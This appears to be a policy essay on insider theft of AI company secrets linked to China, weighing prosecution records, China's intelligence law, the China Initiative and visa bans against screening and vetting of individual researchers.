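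Lyons points to three theft cases at Apple's self-driving car programme that involved China. In one of them, the engineer Xiaolang Zhang took paternity leave in 2018, visited China and then told his manager that he was leaving to work for a Chinese carmaker. The manager's suspicion was enough to start an inquiry, and Apple's records showed that Zhang had been downloading far more than usual. He pleaded guilty in 2022. The warning signs were again the downloads and the new employer. Lyons says that espionage was part of the reason Apple abandoned the car, but it can't have been the only reason, because the project had suffered a decade of delays and changes of plan.

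A ban on Chinese staff would not stop all theft for Chinese companies, because they also recruit people who aren't Chinese. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, made control software for wind turbines. In 2011 its largest customer, the Chinese company Sinovel, promised a lucrative contract to a Serbian engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary in return for the source code. Sinovel then stopped paying its bills. American Superconductor lost more than $1 billion in market value and over 600 of its 900 jobs, according to Lyons.

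A ban on foreign citizens would also not have stopped Chenguang Gong, an engineer who stole designs for missile-detection technology and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Gong was a naturalised American who had been applying to Chinese talent programmes for years. Those applications were a warning sign, though his employer may have had no way to see them. The risk also isn't confined to citizens of rival countries. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* reports that a citizen of Israel, a close American ally, conspired to steal semiconductor designs.

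Micron, an American maker of memory chips, estimated that it lost up to $8.75 billion in another theft. Lyons says employees passed Micron's manufacturing process to Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker. The Taiwanese company UMC pleaded guilty and paid a $60 million fine, but a federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. As in Ding's case, prosecutors could show that someone took the secrets but couldn't prove the case against the Chinese side.

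### How a state can recruit an employee

Money is the simplest method and has the most evidence behind it. Sinovel offered a contract, Rongshu offered Ding a salary and a senior title, and Ding also hoped to make a fortune from his own company. A state can provide this money through companies it owns or supports, so an employee may help a government while thinking only about a new job.

Talent programmes are a more formal version of this. A Chinese ministry, city or district pays researchers abroad to return, or to share their work while keeping their American posts. Lyons says that some offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more, along with housing, laboratories and shares in a company. He adds that American law doesn't require participants to tell a new employer about the arrangement, so the employer may not know that an engineer has a second salary. Most of what the programmes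 pay for is legal, since any country may try to attract its scientists home. The danger is greatest when someone secretly works for both sides, or when the reward depends on bringing over an employer's technology.

In late 2023, Ding applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. He had finished uploading Google's files more than seven months earlier, so the application can't have prompted the theft, though he may already have known that such money existed. Membership of a talent programme is also weak evidence of wrongdoing. Federal prosecutors accused Qing Wang, a researcher at the Cleveland Clinic, of hiding money from one, then dropped the case. Wang's lawyer said Wang had disclosed the money, according to AIP.

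A state can also threaten an employee's family. This is the hardest method to screen for, because an employee under pressure may have a clean record, no debts and no wish to help Beijing. None of the cases above depended on such a threat. That doesn't show that threats are rare, since victims have good reason to keep quiet. But the case for treating relatives in China as a major risk is based more on China's power over them than on known thefts of AI secrets.

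### What China's intelligence law requires

People who want tighter limits often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 10 lets them work inside and outside China.

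Lyons told senators that Chinese citizens "face imprisonment" if they refuse, but the law is less definite. Article 28 punishes obstructing intelligence work with a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and with prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. It doesn't make clear whether politely declining a request counts as obstruction. Article 8 also requires the agencies to respect citizens' rights, though a citizen would have little chance of enforcing this.

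Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends abroad. Murray Scot Tanner, writing for the legal website Lawfare in 2017, saw the law as a shift from defending against spies to demanding active help with spying. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm acting for Huawei, told an American regulator in 2018 that the law didn't apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Article 7 applies to "any citizen" and doesn't exclude those abroad, which supports Tanner's reading. But no clause expressly extends the duty to citizens living abroad, and Chinese police can't detain someone in the United States.

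Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, seems to have given the best answer to Zhong Lun. He argued that the Chinese government isn't reliably bound by its own statutes, so limits in the text offer little protection. The same reasoning weakens the other side's usual argument. If Beijing can put pressure on an engineer's parents with or without a law, then the 2017 law didn't create the danger, and an employer can't use it to predict which engineers will give in. China also doesn't recognise dual nationality, so the duty in Article 7 no longer covers an engineer who becomes American, although the engineer's parents may be just as exposed as before.

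The law is therefore a reason to think that a Chinese citizen would find it hard to refuse a request, but it isn't evidence of how many citizens receive one.

### Know-how that leaves legally

Ding distinguished between stealing and changing jobs. When Rongshu's chairman asked in 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were confidential "but knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was about half right. American courts can protect a specific secret even if an employee has only memorised it. But employees may take their general skill and experience wherever they like, and California refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid them to join a competitor.

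Yang Zhilin, one of the ten researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to China, shows how much expertise can leave this way. Yang studied at Tsinghua University, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and helped write two influential papers on language models with colleagues there and at Google. He returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, now one of the country's leading AI companies. The papers were public, and doctoral students are meant to use what they learn. Yang wasn't a spy, so a background check would have found nothing to object to.

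Yang's legal return has probably done more for Chinese AI than everything Ding stole. Ding's company had two full-time employees and one part-timer when he was presenting it to investors. The United States could have kept Yang's skills from China only by persuading him to stay or by refusing him a place to begin with, and if refused, he might have built a company in Beijing anyway. People who treat Chinese progress as evidence of theft are therefore likely to overestimate how much is stolen. Toner, who takes the threat from insiders seriously, warned senators against assuming that Chinese advances rest solely on theft. Some copying also needs no insider. Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using over 24,000 accounts to train their models on its outputs.

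### Why the number of prosecutions is a poor guide

Lyons says the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. He gives no source for the thousands, and the figures cover every industry, so nobody can use them to calculate a rate for AI companies.

Lyons's reasons for thinking that most theft goes unreported are stronger than his numbers. A company that reports a theft must help with an investigation that can last for years, and it receives none of the fines. It may also upset its shareholders and face retaliation in the Chinese market. Accounting rules require a company to disclose a loss only if the loss is probable and can be estimated, and few companies can estimate what a stolen design will be worth to a competitor in five years. Companies would have these incentives to stay quiet even if Lyons had no services to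 offer.

Any estimate of the risk depends heavily on the share of thefts that go unreported. All the figures in the following example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people at American AI companies had access to valuable secrets for five years, and courts convicted one of them of theft. Suppose also that each theft costs American society $10 billion, as in the earlier example of a researcher worth $5 million a year more than the best replacement.

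| Share of thefts that end in a conviction | Thefts implied by one conviction | Yearly chance that a given person steals | Expected yearly loss per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 in 50,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 5,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 500 | $20 million |

The researcher is worth far more than the expected loss in the first two rows, but only a quarter of it in the last. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. It is also very hard to estimate the number of thefts from a single conviction. Even if each theft had exactly a one-in-ten chance of leading to a conviction, 45 thefts would still produce no more than one conviction about 5 per cent of the time. But $10 billion is surely too high for an average theft. Ding's seems to have cost much less, partly because the FBI caught him before he left.

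Prosecutions are an even worse guide to which nationality is most dangerous, because investigators find more thieves where they look harder. Suppose two groups of engineers, equal in size, each contain ten thieves. If the FBI catches half the thieves in the group it watches closely and a tenth of those in the other, it will make five arrests in the first group and one in the second, and the first will look five times as dangerous even though both have the same number of thieves.

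There is some reason to think this has happened with Chinese researchers. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including that of Anming Hu, a Canadian professor at the University of Tennessee. After a judge acquitted Hu, his lawyer said that a directive to look for Chinese espionage had driven the FBI to invent a crime, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. Hu's lawyer was not a neutral source, but the judge found no evidence that Hu had schemed to defraud NASA.

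Court records can also undercount thefts linked to China. A company with customers in China has more to fear from accusing a Chinese competitor than an American one, and a suspect who reaches Beijing is unlikely to stand trial. China's government also has more reason than most to want American AI secrets, and it pays people to bring technology home, so the risk is unlikely to be exactly the same for every nationality. But the court records can't show how large the difference is, and even a large difference would leave nearly all Chinese researchers innocent. If the yearly chance of theft were 1 in 5,000 for other staff and ten times as high for Chinese citizens, 499 out of 500 Chinese citizens would steal nothing in a given year.

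### The loss from one theft of model weights

None of the thieves above took the weights of a leading AI model, but weights have leaked through people with authorised access. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights online. In 2024 the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. Neither leak seems to have involved a spy, and neither did much lasting harm, because both companies were already giving models away.

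A secret copy of an unreleased model would be far more serious, since the thief could use it without alerting anyone. The public record can't rule out a substantial risk of this. If the chance of such a theft were 5 per cent a year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of getting through four years without one. If a theft cost $10 billion, the expected loss would be $500 million a year. The lack of a known case is therefore not a good reason for a company to relax, though it isn't evidence that a theft is likely either. The 5 per cent is a guess, and 0.5 per cent would be just as reasonable.

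The public also can't know how many employees AI companies have quietly dismissed, what the FBI has found but kept classified, or whether a Chinese laboratory has trained a model with a stolen method. Nobody outside the companies knows how many people can reach the most valuable secrets, a number needed to calculate the rate of theft. Lyons proposes that companies report state-backed theft to the Justice Department in confidence and receive a share of any fines. This would encourage companies to report thefts and give officials a better count, though only of the thefts that companies had noticed.

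## What have past restrictions on Chinese researchers prevented, and what have they cost?

Nobody knows how often insiders steal, but we can look at what happened after the American government imposed two restrictions that fell mainly on Chinese researchers. The China Initiative was a campaign of prosecutions that ran from 2018 to 2022, and Proclamation 10043 is a visa ban dating from 2020. Their effects are hard to isolate because both coincided with a trade war and a pandemic, while China was spending heavily to bring its scientists home. The best studies find that Chinese students and researchers became less willing to work in America, but there is no comparable estimate of how many thefts the restrictions prevented.

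### What the China Initiative prosecuted

Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, including at universities. It gave priority to cases linked to China but created no new crimes. The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. It also said that around 60 per cent of trade-secret cases had some link to China, though both shares depend partly on where investigators looked.

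The Justice Department never said which cases belonged to the China Initiative. MIT Technology Review made the fullest count in December 2021 and found 77 cases against 148 defendants. Only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers ordinary theft of trade secrets as well as theft for a foreign government. Another 23 concerned "research integrity", which usually meant an academic hadn't told a funding agency about a Chinese job or grant. The rest included hacking and breaches of export law.

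Courts had convicted only 40 of the 148 defendants by then, but most of the others still faced charges, and many of them were in China, where American courts couldn't reach them.

The Initiative did catch some people stealing trade secrets. The National Association of Scholars, a conservative academic group, lists a hospital researcher who was sent to prison for conspiring to steal trade secrets and sell them in China. She had also applied to several Chinese talent programmes. Holden Thorp, who edits the Science journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China early. That is too strong a claim about the whole Initiative, but it is more accurate about the professors. Rowe, in the William & Mary Law Review, found that almost all the professors in the cases examined were convicted of some crime,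 but none were charged with economic espionage. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, for example, was found guilty of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and leaving Chinese income off his tax returns, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*.

### The case against Gang Chen

The best-known failure was the prosecution of Gang Chen, a naturalised American born in China who had headed MIT's mechanical engineering department. Federal agents arrested him on January 14, 2021. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement in a tax return, but didn't accuse him of stealing anything.

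MIT told its staff that it would pay for Chen's defence, and within a week a letter supporting him had nearly 200 signatures, according to The Wire China. A year later the government dropped every charge and admitted that it could no longer meet its burden of proof, according to Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. By then Chen's laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. MIT seems to have judged the case better than the prosecutors did, though a critic could have attributed its support to self-interest, since Chen was a valuable member of its faculty.

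### Why the department stopped, and who wants to start again

Matthew Olsen, then the department's head of national security, ended the Initiative the following month in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). He said the department had wanted a coherent approach to the Chinese government's activities, and that genuine security concerns had driven its prosecutions. But he said grouping cases under China's name had helped create the impression that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with Chinese ties. Academics had warned him that the grant-fraud cases were frightening scientists away. Olsen also argued that the department would find it harder to protect the communities Beijing targets if those communities stopped trusting it.

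Olsen continued prosecuting Chinese spies but put academic cases under closer supervision. He told prosecutors to weigh whether the researcher had meant to deceive, whether the omission mattered, and whether it had any connection to national or economic security. Researchers who voluntarily corrected old disclosures would be less likely to face charges.

Supporters of the Initiative suspect that politics ended it. Ziemnick (2022), in *Department of Justice Announces the End of the China Initiative*, wrote that President Biden had felt pressure before taking office to drop the programme. Supporters can also point to the scale of the FBI's work. Three weeks before Olsen's speech, FBI director Christopher Wray said that over 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new counterintelligence case about every 12 hours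 (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025). At that rate the FBI would open about 730 cases a year, while the Initiative produced 77 prosecutions in three years. But an investigation may find nothing, and agents may prefer to watch a spy rather than arrest one. Wray's numbers are therefore poor evidence of how much theft the Initiative stopped, though they are good evidence that the FBI was worried.

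In 2024 the House of Representatives voted 237–180 to create a similar "CCP Initiative", with 23 Democrats in favor, AIP reported, but the bill didn't become law. In September 2025 a House committee backed another attempt, included in a spending bill, by 34 votes to 28. The committee's chairman, Tom Cole, defended the plan as necessary to counter China, but lawmakers removed it from the bill after civil rights groups objected (Samson, 2026, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*). A new version, the *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), reached the full House in June 2026.

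Investigators may not need the new law. In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who defended Gang Chen, said he was seeing a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers linked to China (Seth 2026, *'China Initiative 2.0'*). Most hadn't led to charges. Fisher hears mainly from people who want a lawyer, so his caseload may exaggerate the change. But agents can frighten a laboratory by searching someone's home, even if they never bring a case.

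### The visa ban on graduates of certain universities

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020 and Biden kept, bars Chinese citizens from coming to the United States for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of putting civilian research to military use. It exempts undergraduates and fields that officials consider harmless. The government has never published a list of these institutions. Students and their advisers believe they include seven universities with old ties to the defence industry, among them Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University in Beijing.

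Georgetown's CSET estimated in 2021 that the order could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate degrees in science and engineering each year. The State Department counted 1,964 refusals under the order in the 2021 fiscal year. That count probably understates how many people the order kept out, because students who expect a refusal may never apply.

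A degree from a military-linked university is a better warning sign than Chinese citizenship alone, since some of these universities do a great deal of weapons research. But it is still crude, because an exam score at 18 may have decided where a student went. A machine-learning student who went to Harbin for that reason can be barred, while a school classmate who got into a different university is free to apply.

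The government hasn't published evidence that the order prevented a theft. Chen Song, the Stanford visitor accused of hiding military links, resembled the people the order was meant to stop, but prosecutors dropped that case too.

### How many researchers were afraid?

For *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Forty-two per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Fifty-one per cent felt unsafe and 21 per cent were unsure, which together make up the often-quoted 72 per cent who didn't feel safe.

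The survey probably overstates the fear, as its researchers warn. The Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigned against the Initiative, distributed it through its members and through Chinese-American professional associations. People the FBI had questioned were presumably more likely to reply than people who had noticed no change. Engineers and computer scientists, who were more frightened than most, made up 35 per cent of the sample but 18 per cent of a comparable group in census data. Their odds of being afraid to do research were about twice those of mathematicians and physical scientists of similar rank and background.

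In mid-2021 the University of Arizona and the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, surveyed scientists with Chinese names at 83 universities and a similar number of other scientists. Of the respondents who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt racially profiled by the American government, compared with about 9 per cent of the rest. General gloom among academics is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. But only 6.8 per cent of the scientists replied. If Chinese scientists replied at that same rate, and nobody who ignored the survey felt profiled, the true share would be about 3 per cent. That is implausibly low, but with so few replies, the exact figure of 42 per cent is unreliable.

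A third survey, led from the University of Michigan, had the highest response rate, at 32 per cent, though it covered only five universities and 295 people. It found that 59 per cent didn't feel safe, slightly more than in the survey by Xie and colleagues, but only 32 per cent had considered moving to Asia, compared with 46 per cent in the Xie survey. Fear was evidently common, but the surveys differ more on how many people might leave because of it.

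None of these studies can show how much of the fear came from the Initiative. When Xie and colleagues asked why people felt unsafe, 67 per cent chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian violence, which had become a much greater worry during the pandemic. Respondents who meant to avoid federal grants were more specific, and 84 per cent of them feared legal trouble over mistakes in forms. That fear plausibly comes from prosecutions over undisclosed ties rather than arrests of people who stole trade secrets.

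Thinking about leaving also doesn't mean that a researcher will leave. In the same survey, 89 per cent wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, and Carnegie found that 87 of the 100 elite AI researchers it tracked were still at American institutions six years later.

### Did the Initiative drive people to China?

Departures from America rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative began, according to *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the later version of the study by Xie and colleagues. The study tracked scientists with Chinese surnames through the addresses on their papers. The number leaving America for any country grew from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021.

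Departures had been climbing for years before the Initiative, so that 75 per cent doesn't measure the Initiative's effect. Xie and colleagues counted 77 engineers and computer scientists who moved to China in 2010 and 196 in 2018. As a simple check, the table compares the later counts with two projections of the earlier trend.

| Year | Actual moves to China | If the yearly increase had stayed the same in number | If it had stayed the same in percentage |
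|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 202 | 211 | 220 |
| 2020 | 244 | 226 | 248 |
| 2021 | 298 | 241 | 278 |
| Total | 744 | About 680 | About 750 |

The Initiative coincided with about 65 extra departures in this group over three years under one assumption, and with none under the other. Travel bans may have hidden a larger effect by keeping people in America who wanted to leave. But the data stop in December 2021, so someone who published from Beijing that year and returned to Boston the next would count as having left for good.

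China was also attracting scientists, and its talent programmes had begun well before 2018. The number of ethnically Chinese scientists who published in selective chemistry, physics and life science journals and moved to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*. More than half came from the United States.

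Evidence about computer science professors has a similar weakness. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) counted 1,078 such professors of Chinese descent in the United States and found that about half had been professors for seven years or less, which it takes as a sign of damage to the senior ranks. But the paper also reports that the total grew by around 10 per cent a year, and any group growing steadily at that rate will have gained 49 per cent of its members in the past seven years, even if nobody leaves.

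The most convincing study, *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024), used the online CVs of about 129,000 people who began science doctorates around the world between 2008 and 2019. It compared the change after 2016 among students with Chinese names with the change among everyone else. If American universities had become more expensive for all foreigners, both groups would have turned away, so the comparison would cancel out much of that effect.

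Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme, a fall of 15 per cent relative to the average for all students. Among those from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Chinese graduates of American universities also became 3.6 points less likely to take their first job there. Flynn and colleagues estimate that America lost 5,760 Chinese doctoral students between 2016 and 2019, but this total is rough because it relies on CVs posted online, and people who post them aren't typical.

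The pandemic can't explain these results, because the data end before it. The appeal of staying in China doesn't explain the missing students well either, since they went to other English-speaking countries. But the decline started in 2016, two years before the Initiative. It was steeper at universities in Republican-leaning states, and some of the study's other results also hold for ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Flynn and colleagues conclude that students were reacting to a general sense of hostility. If so, ending the Initiative would not have brought all of them back, and a narrow new rule might do much less harm than we would expect from these numbers, provided students believed it was narrow.

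Newer counts are harder to interpret. CNN's McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong found at least 85 scientists who had left American posts for Chinese institutions since the start of 2024, including more than half a dozen AI experts. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) adds more than a dozen very prominent ones in 2026. Neither count is compared with how many might have left in an ordinary year or how many moved the other way, so they don't show how much of the movement is due to visa policy since 2025 rather than research cuts or better offers.

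### What happened to research?

Restrictions can also reduce the research done by scientists who stay in America. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began asking universities about undisclosed foreign money. By July 2021 the known inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, 90 per cent of them because of links to China.

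*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 life scientists in America who had published with colleagues in China with 78,086 who had worked only with colleagues in other foreign countries. After 2018, the first group's output of papers fell by about 2 per cent relative to the second's, and citations of their papers fell by about 10 per cent. In interviews, scientists said they had lost students, equipment and collaborators. Two had gone without NIH funding for several years.

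The gap began to open in 2019, before the pandemic. But China's borders were closed for longer than most, which would have hurt people with Chinese collaborators more than people with French ones. Jia and colleagues respond that the decline was greatest in the fields that relied most on NIH money, which border closures wouldn't explain. Citations can also fall without the research getting worse. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began citing American work less after 2016, and authors with Chinese contacts may have lost more of those citations. The finding that some harm followed the inquiries is fairly solid, but the "10 per cent" figure doesn't mean that a tenth of the science disappeared.

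Flynn and colleagues found a comparable decline across science and engineering. Ethnically Chinese researchers in America became 8 to 11 per cent less productive relative to others, and 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. In AI, some who stopped publishing may have joined companies that keep their results secret. Flynn and colleagues also cite Sim and Hong, who found that the tensions made highly skilled Chinese immigrants in private companies work harder. A fall in university papers therefore doesn't show that researchers at AI companies became less productive.

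*Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2024) argues that America may lose less than people assume when a scientist goes to China. The newer Stanford brief gives some reason for concern about what China gains. When local scientists wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of their own work, measured by citations, rose by about 8 per cent that year and 15 per cent three years later. Those figures come mostly from chemistry and physics, with weaker effects in the life sciences, and don't cover AI.

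### The example of Qian Xuesen

People who oppose restrictions usually mention Qian Xuesen. Qian came to the United States from China in 1935, studied at MIT and the California Institute of Technology, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his security clearance over allegations that he had been a Communist. Officials stopped him from leaving the country and restricted his movements until 1955, when they deported him to China during talks about American prisoners held there. Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles.

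Deporting Qian was probably a terrible decision, but one case can't show that restrictions usually backfire. We remember Qian because of what he did afterwards, and we wouldn't have heard of a deported engineer who achieved little. A fair test would include everyone the government drove out in those years. China also had Soviet help with its first missiles and might have built them later without him. And it had very few rocket scientists in 1955, so Qian mattered far more to China than almost any AI researcher could now that it trains over half the authors at AI's largest conference.

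Supporters of strict security can point to Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who became a British citizen, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, and gave its design to the Soviet Union. Keeping Fuchs out would have been as wise as keeping Qian in the United States, but these two cases don't show how common people like Fuchs are compared with people like Qian.

### Counting the thefts that never happened

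Economists can use CVs to count the students who choose Toronto over Pittsburgh, but they can't count the engineers who consider copying files and decide that the risk of prison is too great. Court records don't help much, because if the China Initiative had deterred theft perfectly, there would have been fewer thieves to prosecute and the program would have seemed ineffective.

The number of thefts that Proclamation 10043 prevents depends heavily on how likely the people it excludes were to steal. If consulates turn away 2,000 people a year, each of whom would have spent five years with access to something worth stealing, and the yearly chance of theft is 1 in 5,000 per person, then each year's refusals prevent two thefts. America would be giving up 1,000 graduate researchers for each theft prevented. If the chance is 1 in 500, the refusals prevent 20 thefts, at 100 researchers each. Most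 doctoral students have no access to valuable secrets, so the number prevented could well be lower than two, but a few students with access to a leading laboratory's unpublished methods could matter a great deal.

Studies of lost students also count anyone who would have stolen something as a loss. The published numbers therefore measure the harm the restrictions did but not any thefts they prevented. The restrictions may have prevented several serious thefts or none, and we can't tell which from the public evidence.

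## Can screening pick out risky individuals without excluding a nationality?

Suppose an AI lab employs 1,000 researchers, 300 of them Chinese nationals. Three of the 1,000 are compromised, meaning they are passing secrets to an outsider or would if asked, and two of those three are Chinese nationals. These figures are invented, but they show roughly what a nationality ban and a check on individuals can each achieve.

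Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are Chinese nationals. Three of the 1,000 are compromised, including two of the Chinese nationals. A ban on Chinese nationals would remove 300 people and stop two of the three. Suppose the lab instead keeps everyone and checks for bulk copying, hidden second jobs and undisclosed payments from abroad. If the check catches 60 per cent of compromised researchers and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest, it will on average catch 1.8 of the three and flag 30 innocent people. It would stop nearly as many compromised researchers as the ban but affect about 32 people instead of 300.

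But about 30 of those 32 people are innocent. When guilt is this rare, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. A lab that dismissed everyone it flagged would lose about 17 innocent researchers for each guilty one. It would do better to suspend flagged researchers' access to the most sensitive material for a few weeks and ask questions, then clear most of them. A ban on Chinese researchers would give the innocent ones no way to be cleared.

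| Measure | Guilty people stopped, out of three | Innocent people affected | People affected for each guilty person stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, if two of the three are Chinese | 2 | 298 | 150 |
| Ban, if all three are Chinese | 3 | 297 | 100 |
| Check that catches 60% and wrongly flags 3% | 1.8 | 30 | 18 |
| Check that catches 20% and wrongly flags 10% | 0.6 | 100 | 167 |

A weak check is a poor substitute for the ban. If it catches only 20 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent people, it affects slightly more people than the ban does for each thief it stops, and about half the time it catches no one.

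The ban also looks better if all three compromised researchers are Chinese. It then stops 1.2 more of them than the good check, but it removes 267 more innocent people, even if the lab dismisses everyone the check flags. If each researcher is worth $5 million a year more than a replacement, as in the earlier example, losing those 267 people costs about $1.3 billion a year, so the ban is better only if each compromised researcher would do more than about $1.1 billion of damage a year. That threshold rises to about $6.7 billion if two of the three are Chinese, and both thresholds are about ten times as high if only three researchers in 10,000 are compromised. A ban could therefore make sense in principle, but only if thefts are hugely expensive and nearly all the thieves are Chinese, or if the lab has no decent way of checking individuals.

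A lab could also run the check on Chinese nationals alone. About one in eight of the people flagged would be guilty, compared with one in 36 if the lab checked only the other 700. A lab with few investigators might well prefer this approach. However, the advantage comes entirely from the assumption that two of the three guilty people are Chinese, and the court records are too limited to show how large the real difference is. A foreign intelligence service that knew about the policy could also recruit from the 700 people the lab didn't check.

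Toner asked senators for "a scalpel" rather than "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures". She meant the ability to identify particular people who shouldn't have access to valuable secrets and to monitor those who have access. Her argument holds up arithmetically as long as the checks are reasonably accurate. She didn't estimate their accuracy in her testimony, and AI companies don't appear to have published any error rates of their own.

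### Matching the check to the access

A lab can limit false alarms by checking fewer people closely. In their Just Security article on vetting, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel propose checking employees more closely the more harm their access could do.

For most employees, a lab would only check their immigration status and search for their names on government lists of restricted people and organisations. It would also review the foreign contacts of those who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The few who could move the raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking them for as long as they had that access.

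A strict check does much less damage when it covers few people. If 30 of the lab's 1,000 researchers can copy the weights, a check that wrongly flags 20 per cent of innocent people would flag about six of them, and the lab could probably find them other work. Checking all 1,000 researchers the same way would wrongly flag about 200.

The middle group may be very large. Researchers at an AI company use unreleased models all the time, so a review of everyone who queries one could cover most of the research staff. The proposal also focuses on files and models, which makes it less useful for protecting algorithmic secrets. The person who designed the last training run may not be allowed to copy the weights, but may know more worth stealing than an engineer who is. A lab that wanted to protect its methods would have to grade people by what they know as well as what they can copy.

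Khawam and Schnabel would put these checks inside a technology control plan, an employer's written procedures for who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and regular self-evaluation in such a plan.

At an AI lab, the plan might start with a list of projects likely to involve controlled information, such as tests of a model's knowledge of weapons. The lab would then decide who may work on each project and set door locks and computer accounts to match. A Chinese engineer on a work visa could keep improving the company's coding assistant, but their badge wouldn't open the room where the weapons tests take place, and their account couldn't reach the model used in them. The lab would keep logs and audit them to check whether people were following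 the rules.

Screening doesn't have to catch everyone, since it is only one part of the plan. If screening misses 40 per cent of guilty employees and monitoring later catches half of those, only 20 per cent escape both. The real figure would be higher if people who are good at hiding a foreign salary are also good at hiding their downloads.

Chinese citizens with clean records can still face legal limits. An engineer on a visa who has passed every check may still need a deemed-export licence, though the government can make its approval conditional on the safeguards in the employer's plan. Under arms-export law, the policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals, whatever their record. Khawam and Schnabel want any resulting exclusion to apply only to certain weapons-related tests, not to the use of advanced models in general.

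### The "substantive contacts" test

Khawam and Schnabel take the idea of reviewing foreign contacts from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the main American arms-export rules. The section covers foreign companies that employ people from other countries and are allowed to receive American military technology. A typical case is a Canadian aircraft manufacturer with an engineer from a third country. American officials used to ask these companies to identify staff by nationality and origin, which caused friction with allies over human rights and privacy.

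The rule now gives the foreign company two ways to comply. Its employee can hold a security clearance from the company's own government, or the company can screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. These contacts include travel to a restricted country, personal contacts and business ties there, a home there, and a salary or other regular payments from it, according to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers*. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to American officials on request.

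An American AI company can copy this test but gets no exemption by doing so, because the section covers only foreign companies and organisations. The rules also treat nationalities differently. A simpler exemption covers employees who are citizens only of NATO or European Union members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland, and the contacts test applies only where domestic law prevents a company from using that exemption.

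The rule also presumes that an employee with substantive contacts in the most restricted countries, including China, poses a risk of passing on the technology, unless the State Department decides otherwise. An engineer who calls her mother in Shanghai every Sunday could therefore be presumed a risk. A lab that borrowed the test could drop this presumption and focus on second salaries and undisclosed businesses, which are much better warning signs than calls to family.

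### How security clearances treat relatives in China

Khawam and Schnabel would adapt the security-clearance guidelines known as SEAD-4 for the most sensitive posts. In them, the Security Executive Agent (2017), the official in charge of clearance policy, tells officials to consider thirteen subjects. These include foreign influence, but also debt, drug use, criminal conduct, outside jobs and misuse of computers. Officials must weigh favourable and unfavourable facts together, which is called the "whole-person concept".

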